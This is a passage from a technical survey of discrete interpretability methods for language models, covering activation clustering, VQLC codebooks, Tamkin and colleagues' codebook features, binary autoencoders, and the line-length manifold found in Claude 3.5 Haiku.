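This formula makes rare concepts more likely to be merged into larger clusters. The penalty for merging a group of 5 activations into a cluster of 1,000 is about 5 times the squared distance between their means, whereas the penalty for merging two clusters of 500 is 250 times theirs. The two large clusters would have to be about seven times closer together than the other pair to have the lower penalty. The BERT study set K to 1,000 to avoid having many clusters of more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. That rule considers only the size of the clusters, not whether they separate states that the model treats differently.

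*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) uses the clusters to explain single predictions. Its method, LACOAT, clusters the activations of training texts into 400 or 600 groups. For a new text, it finds the words that most influenced the prediction, uses a linear classifier to assign each word's activation to a cluster, and prompts ChatGPT to describe what the cluster and the text have in common.

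Assigning cluster labels also introduces error. On held-out activations from BERT's last layer, the classifier chose the correct cluster 84% of the time for a part-of-speech task and 68% for movie-review sentiment. The correct cluster was among its top five predictions 99% and 94% of the time, respectively. This suggests that many activations lie close to boundaries between clusters, so a single label makes the assignment look more certain than it is.

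Some information disappears before clustering begins. Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of activations, so LACOAT limits the computation by dropping words that occur fewer than five times and keeping at most 20 occurrences of each remaining word. A rare word that signals something dangerous would never get its own cluster. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) uses K-means because it requires much less computation, but notes that K-means assumes spherical clusters and may miss irregular boundaries.

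### Learning a codebook with VQLC

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, replace clustering with a small network trained on the frozen model's activations. Their method, VQLC, has an encoder, a codebook of 400 vectors and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into

$$z_e=\mathrm{LN}\big(W h+b+r(h)\big),$$

where LN rescales the vector to a standard mean and variance, and r is a small nonlinear correction. The method then replaces $z_e$ with the nearest codebook vector, $z_q$, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from $z_q$ alone. The code therefore carries at most $\log_2 400\approx 8.6$ bits per token.

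After each batch of tokens, every codebook vector $e_j$ moves toward the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it:

$$n_j\leftarrow 0.99\,n_j+0.01\,c_j,\qquad m_j\leftarrow 0.99\,m_j+0.01\,s_j,\qquad e_j=m_j/n_j.$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of outputs assigned to entry j in the batch and $s_j$ is their sum. This is close to k-means run one batch at a time, except that the encoder also changes during training.

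If a codebook entry receives no tokens for 100 training steps, VQLC moves it to one of the encoder outputs that the codebook fits worst, with at most two such moves per step. VQLC also starts the codebook with encoder outputs that lie far apart. Both choices give unusual activations a better chance of getting an entry than they would have under Ward's criterion. However, VQLC uses the same word filter as LACOAT, which removes the rarest words beforehand.

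The encoder and decoder minimize

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+0.25\,\|z_e-\mathrm{sg}[z_q]\|^2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps encoder outputs close to their codebook vectors. The notation sg means that training treats $z_q$ as a constant in that term. Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so the gradient is passed to the encoder as if there were no quantization step. After training, the method averages the encoder outputs assigned to each entry and uses that average as the concept vector.

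Yu, Garg and colleagues tested how the methods scale on activations with 2,048 dimensions from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 9 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 2.5 GB for 500,000 tokens |
| K-means | 7 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 17.5 GB for 500,000 tokens |
| LACOAT | 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens | 229 GB for 200,000 tokens |

LACOAT failed beyond 200,000 tokens. That many tokens form about 20 billion pairs, and storing an 8-byte distance for each pair takes 160 GB. VQLC's advantage over k-means is less fundamental than its advantage over LACOAT, because VQLC saves memory by processing data in batches, and some versions of k-means already do the same.

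### What removing a concept direction tests

To check whether a concept matters to a prediction, Yu, Garg and colleagues take the activation from which the model makes its decision, find its concept vector v, and remove the component along v:

$$h_\perp=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

They then measure how much the model's confidence in its prediction changes. The table gives the average change for three datasets: news articles on four topics (AG News), movie reviews (ERASER), and online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic (Jigsaw). RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and Llama 2 is an open model from Meta.

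| Dataset | Method | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama 2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | VQLC | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.028 | 0.195 |
| | K-means | 0.718 | 0.504 | 0.010 | 0.203 |
| | LACOAT | 0.722 | 0.748 | 0.026 | 0.196 |
| ERASER | VQLC | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| | K-means | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| | LACOAT | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.041 | 0.063 |
| Jigsaw | VQLC | 0.466 | 0.479 | 0.123 | 0.168 |
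| | K-means | 0.483 | 0.482 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| | LACOAT | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.080 | 0.167 |

VQLC has the highest average over the twelve settings, but only narrowly, at 0.34 against 0.33 for LACOAT and 0.31 for k-means. About two-thirds of the gap between VQLC and k-means comes from BERT on AG News. On the toxicity data, VQLC clearly leads for Llama 2, is level with LACOAT for Qwen, and comes last for the other two models. The choice of measure also matters, since removing VQLC's direction changed 35% of Llama 2's predicted labels on AG News, although the average change in confidence was only 0.028.

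If removing a cluster's mean direction changes the output a lot, the output is sensitive to that direction, but this doesn't show that a person has interpreted the cluster correctly. Activations in a cluster tend to resemble its mean, so removing that direction may remove much of what they have in common, including things unrelated to the cluster's label. In VQLC, the concept vector is an average of encoder outputs, but the test removes it from the original activation. The vector matches the original activations only to the extent that the encoder leaves them unchanged.

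The test also needs a good control. VQLC's evaluation doesn't compare against a random direction. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues included that comparison for LACOAT, though they subtracted the whole cluster mean instead of projecting it out. This changed 46.44% of RoBERTa's toxicity predictions, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed 0.13%. But a random vector is a weak control, because in 768 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to whatever the classifier uses. Subtracting the cluster mean also lowered accuracy from 92% to 52%, about what one would expect on a balanced dataset if most comments ended up with the same prediction.

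A stronger control comes from Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. Their method quantizes activations from one layer and trains a decoder to reconstruct those of a later layer. The decoder also sees the unquantized activations from the earlier layer, so a good reconstruction wouldn't show that the code had kept the information. To test the concepts, the researchers removed directions from sentence representations and measured the accuracy of a separately trained classifier. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, accuracy started at 88% and fell to

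- 82% after they removed a random direction,
- 62% after they removed the vector of another concept in use, and
- 6% after they removed the vector of the assigned concept.

Much of the damage can therefore come from removing any learned direction, although removing the assigned concept did more harm than removing the others in eight of nine comparisons. The 6% accuracy also shows that the information about sentiment is still there. With two classes, a classifier that had lost all of it would be right about half the time, but reversing this classifier's answers would make it right 94% of the time. The removal has only moved the sentence to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

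This kind of test also doesn't determine how many entries the codebook should have. For RoBERTa on AG News, VQLC codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 entries gave confidence changes of 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712. If the test responds mainly to the directions that separate the four news topics, a codebook can score well while losing many other distinctions.

### The limit of one label per token

A cluster label can lose the distinction between abusive and harmless comments. In one case from Yu, Garg and colleagues, Qwen classified a harmless comment containing "hell" and "freaking" as toxic. The comment's VQLC cluster contained both an ordinary request to edit a protected page and a message urging somebody to hang themselves. The researchers interpret the cluster as capturing argumentative interaction. That may be accurate, but membership in this cluster doesn't show whether a comment is abusive. In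 the cross-layer method, an average of 65% of the toxicity-data tokens assigned to each RoBERTa codebook vector came from comments with the same label, compared with 50% by chance.

A token usually has several properties at once. It might be French, part of a quotation, about medicine and insulting. A one-label code needs a separate label for each combination of properties. If m yes-or-no properties vary independently, there are $2^m$ combinations, so 400 labels can't distinguish all the combinations of even nine properties. An SAE could represent nine properties with nine latents. Even if the codebook had one label for French insults and another for English ones, the labels wouldn't show that both are insults. A detector for harmful intent needs this kind of shared property, across many topics and languages.

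A comparison with SAEs gives an idea of how many combinations occur in practice. Yu, Garg and colleagues applied an SAE to the toxicity data using another Qwen model. Labelling each token with its most active latent produced 918 different labels, and labelling it with the set of its five most active latents produced 62,149. Giving each of these sets its own entry would take a codebook more than 150 times the size of VQLC's, and many entries would have very few examples.

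Enlarging the codebook adds less information to the label than the increase in size suggests. Garg and colleagues measured perplexity, the effective number of entries in use, which is calculated the same way as Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features. On movie reviews, perplexity was 139 for a codebook of 400 entries and 185 for one of 1,200. Tripling the number of entries therefore increased the information in the label only from about 7.1 to 7.5 bits.

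Product quantization gets more combinations from a small codebook by cutting each vector into $S$ segments and giving each segment one of $N$ codes, which allows $N^S$ combinations. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) uses it to train a model that predicts codes for groups of adjacent tokens. Four segments with 400 codes each would allow 25.6 billion combinations. However, there is no reason to expect each segment to hold one interpretable property.

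*From Directions to Regions* (2026) keeps the clusters but adds a description of the activation's position inside them. Its mixture of factor analyzers approximates an activation in region k as

$$x\approx\mu_k+W_k z,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions specific to that region, and z gives the position along them. An activation can also belong partly to several regions. *Through the LENS* (2026) applies the same model to systems that process both images and text. The coordinates z can record variation that a bare label discards, such as how insulting a comment is. But each region has its own directions, so the model doesn't by itself identify the insult direction in one region with the insult direction in another.

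Adding several codebook entries together lets different tokens share part of their code without sharing all of it. Tamkin and colleagues do this, but they also retrain the network to work with the codes.

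## Codebook features: a network retrained to use discrete codes

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into a pretrained transformer and continue training it until it works with them, whereas fitting a codebook to recorded activations leaves the network unchanged. Later layers receive the codes in place of the original activations, so the codes are part of the computation as well as a description of it.

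Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that carries each token's information through the layers. The codebooks are applied to the outputs of the heads, the MLPs or both, just before that addition. Each of these heads or MLPs has its own codebook, usually with 10,000 codes.

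### From an activation to a sum of codes

For an activation $a$, the codebook finds the set $S$ of the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to $a$ and outputs their unweighted sum, $\hat a=\sum_{i\in S}c_i$. The output doesn't preserve the length of $a$ or how closely $a$ matched each code. If $k$ is 1 and the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations (3, 1) and (5, 4) both become (1, 0).

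Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat a,\ \mathrm{sg}[a]),\qquad \lambda=1.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Without it, the codes can grow during training, because cosine similarity ignores length. As in VQLC, sg marks a value treated as a constant, so this term adjusts only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that letting it adjust the rest of the network too would damage the model's abilities.

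Selecting codes has no useful gradient, because a small change in a usually leaves the output unchanged. The workaround is the same as in VQLC. It is called the straight-through estimator, and it computes gradients as if the codebook had passed a on unchanged:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}:=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat a}.$$

If a different output would lower the loss, training moves the activation a in that direction, and a may eventually cross into the region of a better code. The selected codes also receive gradients, but the others don't, so many codes are never used.

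Retraining the network along with the codebooks preserves much more accuracy than training the codebooks alone. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, next-token accuracy was 46% with codebooks and full training. Freezing the network and training only the codebooks on the same losses gave 31%, and training the codebooks only to reconstruct activations gave 28%. A retrained network can therefore learn to encode differently, or do without, much of the information that a code discards from a frozen network.

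A codebook that activates k of its C codes for each token can transmit at most $\log_2\binom{C}{k}$ bits per token. With 10,000 codes, that is 14 bits for k = 1, 91 for k = 8 and 804 for k = 100. Tamkin and colleagues compare these figures with the 16,384 bits in a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers. This comparison exaggerates the compression for attention heads, because each of the 16 heads in a layer of the 410M model outputs only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits. With k = 8, those 16 heads can together transmit at most 1,456 bits.

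### A small rise in loss and a large loss of structure

To test the method on a problem with a known answer, the researchers built a random state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten possible successors, all equally likely. A four-layer transformer with 128-dimensional layers read sequences of these states one digit at a time and learned to predict the next digit. The researchers then had each model generate sequences and counted how many of the transitions in them were allowed by the state machine.

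| Codebooks | Loss | Valid transitions | Bits per codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.179 | 96.8% | – |
| Attention only, k = 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% | 11 |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% | 14 |
| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 1.204 | 76.3% | 40 |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% | 185 |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% | 1,113 |

With one code per codebook (k = 1) in both attention and MLPs, the loss rose by only 8%, but more than a third of the generated transitions were invalid. Most of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect predictor choosing among ten equally likely successors has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303 per transition, or 1.151 per digit. The original model was 0.028 above this minimum and the k = 1 model was 0.118 above it, so the avoidable loss at least quadrupled.

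Invalid transitions also add little to the loss. A model that gives 80% of its probability to the valid successors has an extra loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 per transition, or 0.11 per digit, even though a fifth of its transitions would be invalid. The k = 1 model generated invalid transitions more often than that, plausibly because the loss is measured on real sequences, whereas a generated sequence can contain an invalid transition, which puts the model in a context absent from its training data.

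Larger values of k restored nearly all the valid transitions, but the codebook sizes also differ between rows, so k may not be the only cause. At k = 128, there is hardly a bottleneck left. Each attention head in this model outputs 32 numbers, and storing them all at 32-bit precision would take fewer than 1,113 bits.

### Codes for states

Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the k = 1 model. In its last three MLPs, they found codes that fire on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in 40, and others that fire on a particular digit after a particular state. There are 686 possible state-digit combinations, far more than the layer's 128 dimensions. As detectors of states, the codes had an average precision of 97.1%. The best single neuron for each state, with its threshold set to find the same share of cases, averaged 70.5%.

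The researchers then swapped the code for one state with the code for another and ran the rest of the model. Swapping the codes in all the MLPs made the predictions almost entirely match those of the new state. Swapping them in only one MLP had a much smaller effect, so reading or editing one codebook would miss most of the information about the state.

Some codes stood for several states, and this became more common in later layers. States that shared a code had much more similar next-digit predictions than random pairs did. The information bottleneck would favor merging such states if predicting the next token were the only goal. The last MLP used only 247 of its 10,000 codes, so a shortage of codes did not cause the merging. Merging could also erase a concept that matters to an auditor but hardly affects the next token.

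### Results on ordinary text

On Wikipedia text, the 410M model had a loss of 2.41 without codebooks and 2.74 with eight codes per attention head. An ordinary model with 160M parameters had a loss of 2.72, so adding the codebooks raised the loss about as much as removing 60% of the parameters. Using 64 codes per head lowered the loss to 2.55. Codebooks on the MLPs did worse, with a loss of 3.03 at 100 codes per MLP. Splitting each MLP output into 16 segments with separate codebooks reduced this to 2.57, but at 64 codes per segment, each MLP used 1,024 codes per token.

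Many codes in the attention model had recognizable meanings, such as months after a preposition or names starting with B. To test codes that seemed to track a topic, Tamkin and colleagues switched them on while the model generated text. Football came up in 7.5% of texts without intervention, in 47.5% when one of the eight active codes in each chosen codebook was a football code, and in 95% when all eight were. The classifier labeled any text containing a word such as "goal" or "league" as football, so this is good evidence that the codes influence the topic but weak evidence about exactly what they represent. They also report that most codes in a one-layer model had a comprehensible interpretation, but many in their larger models did not.

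### What passes outside the codes

A codebook passes on only the selected codes. An unselected code contributes exactly zero, and a selected code always contributes the same vector, so there is no reconstruction error for later layers to use. An SAE attached to a frozen model does not guarantee this.

The guarantee covers only the places that have codebooks. In the 410M attention model, the MLPs still add continuous vectors to the residual stream, so an auditor who read every code would miss any information in those vectors. The state-machine model has codebooks on both attention and MLPs, so the input digit and 20 codes determine the residual stream exactly at each position. But having every code supports a claim of completeness only if someone has also interpreted each one correctly.

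*CodeUnlearn* (2024) uses codes to make a model forget chosen information. It places a single codebook after the point where the attention layer's output is added to the residual stream, to keep information from bypassing it. Performance dropped sharply with only one active code, so the method uses several.

The larger problem, as with the retrained Atari networks, is that the auditor is examining a different network, so finding no code associated with deception in it is weak evidence about the original. A developer could avoid this by deploying the codebook version, but the 410M version generated text 51% to 69% more slowly and predicted it less accurately.

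*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) criticizes codebook features for this slowdown and for relying mainly on qualitative evidence. Its alternative is to train a model to work both normally and with all but the k most relevant units in each layer switched off, then remove the restriction after training. The result is an ordinary transformer that runs at full speed, but with no limit on what its layers can pass on.

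### The case for discrete symbols

A continuous feature strength is hard to interpret. A strength of 0.52 may reflect uncertainty about whether the feature is present, or confidence that it is weakly present. Tamkin and colleagues add that one direction can hold several features. For instance, a network that computes softmax(x, 2x − 1, 5x − 7) from a strength x can use low, medium and high values for different features. Weak activations, which people tend to ignore, can also carry important information. A code that is either on or off avoids these problems, though a graded property such as sentiment then needs several codes.

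*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) argues for discrete symbols because they can be audited. Giving two inputs the same symbol implies that they are alike in some respect, which a researcher can test. Researchers can also count symbols, compare their frequencies under different conditions, and measure how much information they carry about a known variable. A language model describing the symbols can use only the information that survived the bottleneck, although it can still add its own assumptions.

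Liu's own small test fitted eight codes to patches from 48 videos, using the frozen video encoder V-JEPA 2, and compared pairs of actions such as archery and bowling. The codes carried 0.036 to 0.117 bits about which action a video showed. Liu reports this as 1.2% to 3.9% of the 3 bits that eight codes can carry, but distinguishing two actions takes at most 1 bit, so the codes carried up to about 12% of the possible information. The actions shared most of their codes but used them at different frequencies.

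Because the encoder is frozen, any structure in the symbols was already in its activations, and the encoder never uses the symbols. The symbols record everything that passed through Liu's bottleneck, but the encoder's own computation doesn't pass through it.

### Binary codes for frozen models

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give a frozen model a fully discrete code with many parts. For an activation h with 2,048 entries, the code z has 8,192 bits:

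$$z=\mathrm{step}(hW_{\mathrm{in}}),\qquad \hat h=zW_{\mathrm{out}}+b.$$

Each active bit adds one dictionary vector at a fixed strength. The step function's slope is zero almost everywhere, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead, much as the straight-through estimator does.

Besides the reconstruction error, training penalizes the entropy of the code. If $p_j$ is the fraction of a batch in which bit $j$ is on, the penalty includes $-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$ and a term for correlations between bits. The penalty discourages bits that fire on many unrelated inputs. It measures the rate only roughly, because it omits the entropy term for each bit being off, $-(1-p_j)\log_2(1-p_j)$, and because bits can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

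On one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the binary autoencoder found 3,882 features that a language model could at least partly interpret, compared with 2,540 for a TopK SAE, but its average interpretability score was lower (0.36 compared with 0.44). In two of the five layers tested, its error was close to the TopK SAE's but about 30 and 1,300 times that of a standard ReLU SAE. These results are less favorable than Cho and colleagues' conclusion that making the code binary loses no more information than the alternatives do.

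A compression test by Cho and colleagues shows that a low squared error can be misleading. Storing only the bits that differed from their usual values reduced memory to about 1%, with squared errors of 0.1 or less. But the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations was only 0.68 to 0.86. At 0.68, even rescaling the reconstruction to the best length would leave 54% of the activation's squared length unexplained.

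Reading four bits together as one number cut the error by 40% and roughly halved the number of active features. The researchers suggest that a purely binary code splits continuous properties, such as color, into several features.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) give the best evidence that binary codes have limits. They forced the latents of SAEs and transcoders to be either 0 or 1. (A transcoder is like an SAE, but predicts an MLP's output from its input.) The average binary latent was easier to interpret, but splicing binary codes into the model raised its prediction loss more than splicing in continuous ones.

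The binary transcoders also had more latents that fired very often, including an uninterpretable one that fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they fired, the continuous codes scored slightly better. They suspect that information once carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent latents. The transcoders in this comparison also had a direct linear connection from input to output, so some continuous information bypassed the binary code.

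### Larger networks with bottlenecks

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, try to reduce the memory and compute that codebooks need in models of 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They put a sparse bottleneck before every MLP. The model computes each dictionary vector from its index number instead of storing the dictionary, and finds the active features by searching a hierarchy instead of comparing the activation with every vector. Even so, they estimate that training the larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary transformer to similar ability.

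These MLPs receive only the selected features, but the features' strengths remain continuous. Changing the model's answers on three standard tasks took fewer edits than with SAEs on an ordinary model. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, which supports the argument that one direction can hold several features. The attention layers have no bottleneck because adding one made the features harder to interpret.

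In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present a larger model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. They labelled its training data with over 33,000 concepts and placed one concept layer just before the output. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their experiments, the performance lost by adding the concept layer did not grow with scale.

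Steerling's concept layer is not a discrete code, and part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a bottleneck limited to predefined concepts may discard information the task needs, which is a good reason for the bypass. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) argues against relying on any single readable layer, because it exposes only one cross-section of the model and can't be used to trace a bad output to the computation responsible.

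## Line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a continuous quantity divided among features

Some quantities a model tracks, such as the length of a line of text, vary by degrees, and a discrete code has to divide them into pieces. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that continues such text has to predict where each line ends. Tokens carry no character counts, so the model has to work out how many characters the line already holds, how wide the document's lines are, and whether the next word fits.

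Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. In one of their prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line. For larger tests, the researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku gave high probability to line breaks in the right places.

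### A count that lies on a curve

The researchers began with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents tracked the number of characters since the last line break. One seemed to fire between 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. For most counts, two latents are active, and latents for higher counts cover wider ranges.

This overlap suggested that the latents were covering a continuous curve. To see the curve directly, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions explain 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, though not necessarily most of the activation itself. Within those six directions, the averages trace a twisting curve that resembles a helix. Rebuilding the activations from the ten latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the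 dictionary vectors.

Two interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Setting the activation's components along the leading directions to zero did serious damage only when the next token was a line break. The researchers also changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" prompt. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

$$a' = a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c.$$

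Making this change within the six directions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions separates neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors at a similar length. Along a single straight line, neighbouring counts would be very close together unless the largest had very large activations. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would separate them well but use 150 dimensions.

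### What equal arcs lose

A circle is the simplest curve on which to compare codes. Suppose 150 character positions are evenly spaced around it, and a code divides it into n equal arcs and replaces each position with the mean of its arc. That mean lies slightly inside the circle, and the share of variance lost is

$$1-\left(\frac{\sin(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}\right)^2.$$

| Arcs | Characters per arc | Variance lost | Variance explained |
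|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5 | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| 8 | 18.8 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 16 | 9.4 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 32 | 4.7 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

With 16 arcs the score is nearly perfect, but positions about 9 characters apart can share a code. For instance, counts from 38 to 46 fall in the same arc. On a 45-character line, "tin" fits after 41 characters but not after 42, yet both positions have the same code.

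Haiku's own count is also imprecise. After layer 1, a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, but classifiers trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters. Dividing positions into 16 arcs adds a typical error of 2.7 characters, which would raise the total only to about 5.7 if the two errors were independent. The count becomes more precise in the next few layers, so coarse arcs would add proportionally more error there.

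Graded latents can avoid most of this loss. Take eight latents whose dictionary vectors are spaced around the circle at intervals of Δ = 45°. A point at angle θ past one vector, $d_1$, and before the next, $d_2$, is exactly

$$x=\frac{\sin(\Delta-\theta)}{\sin\Delta}\,d_1+\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\Delta}\,d_2.$$

Halfway between the two vectors, both strengths are 0.54. One character later, they are 0.49 and 0.60. Eight latents with the right strengths can therefore distinguish all 150 positions, although a real SAE's encoder can only approximate these strengths.

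Most of the precision comes from the latents' activation strengths. A researcher who records only which two latents fired can narrow the line length only to one of eight arcs of about 19 characters. Staggering the latents' ranges would help a little, because each latent could then mark two boundaries, where it switches on and where it switches off, but eight latents could still mark at most 16 boundaries.

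### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the width of each finished line at the line break that ends it, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, then compare the current count with that width. They do so by rotating one curve relative to the other. On the toy circle, let u(i) be the vector for count i and u(k) the vector for width k. Rotating the count forward by ε characters and taking the dot product gives

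$$R_\varepsilon u(i)\cdot u(k)=\cos\frac{2\pi(k-i-\varepsilon)}{150}.$$

The dot product is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored the character count and the line width along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to their product, i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line.

A single boundary head can't reliably measure the space left on a line. For example, one head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of three of them distinguishes values that a single head does not. This sum follows a curve, and two dimensions hold 92% of its variance. Removing those two dimensions hurt the model's predictions mostly at line breaks, and changing the position along the curve changed the model's prediction.

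Near the end of the network, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to averages in three dimensions predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (a perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5).

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the heads that look back to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a larger effect were mostly related to code or delimiters.

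### What the latents show and what the geometry adds

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as equivalent descriptions of the same object, apart from reconstruction error. They needed the latents to find the curve. An earlier attempt using only probes and interventions went badly because they didn't know that the model tracks count and width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks.

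A boundary head can be described as a large table of interactions between count latents and width latents, or more simply as one rotation of the curve. The researchers call the extra burden of describing the head with latents a "complexity tax". However, finding a curve takes a lot of work and requires knowing which variable to look for. The researchers relied on latents alone for the steps that choose the next word.

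The latents were also hard to recognize. The researchers saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and understood the differences only after testing them on text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in open models, where automatically generated labels for the counting latents sounded plausible but often failed to describe their role.

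T-Tech also found the curve itself in several open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, three directions explained 97% of the variance among the averages, and the curve made one turn about every 155 characters in text wrapped at 150. The shape alone is weak evidence about how a model counts, because the standard method for finding such directions tends to turn any smoothly changing sequence into waves about as long as the range sampled. Interventions are better evidence, and Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, used them to find three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that track how much of a sentence remains. These heads align curves for position and target length in the same way, and the model reuses them for tasks such as ending DNA sequences and formatting tables.

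### Whether a curve can use up a dictionary

If more latents always describe a curve a little better, a growing dictionary might keep subdividing common curves and never reach rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyze this risk. ("Manifold" is the general term for a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.) They treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features in the data. If feature i occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimizes

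$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature, including the sparsity penalty. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, so extra latents go to rarer features. A curved feature can keep absorbing them.

This can happen even when the reconstruction is already perfect, as with the circle. Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes, can rebuild every point exactly, but adding more latents lowers the sparsity penalty. With ideal strengths, the active latents' strengths sum to 1.27 on average for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the total loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

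For large dictionaries, they assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved and all the others were on or off. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, because most of the remaining latents were used to represent the curved one.

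The values of α and β for real models are unknown. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions. When the points' distance from the centre varied, as the strength of real features does, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This is plausibly because a latent fires when the activation extends far enough in its direction, so it covers a much wider arc for strong activations than for weak ones. The researchers consider this the best argument that curves don't cause the problem in practice, but they leave the question open.

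In Haiku, crosscoders of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that features don't keep subdividing endlessly, at least for this curve. They did find some splitting, with separate latents for the same range of counts on lines of different widths.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found similar stability in two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072. They argue that activations are built from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them. But Haiku's counting latents also persist across dictionary sizes, and each covers only a segment of a curve, so persistence doesn't show that a latent is a natural unit of the model's computation.

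### Looking for whole curves

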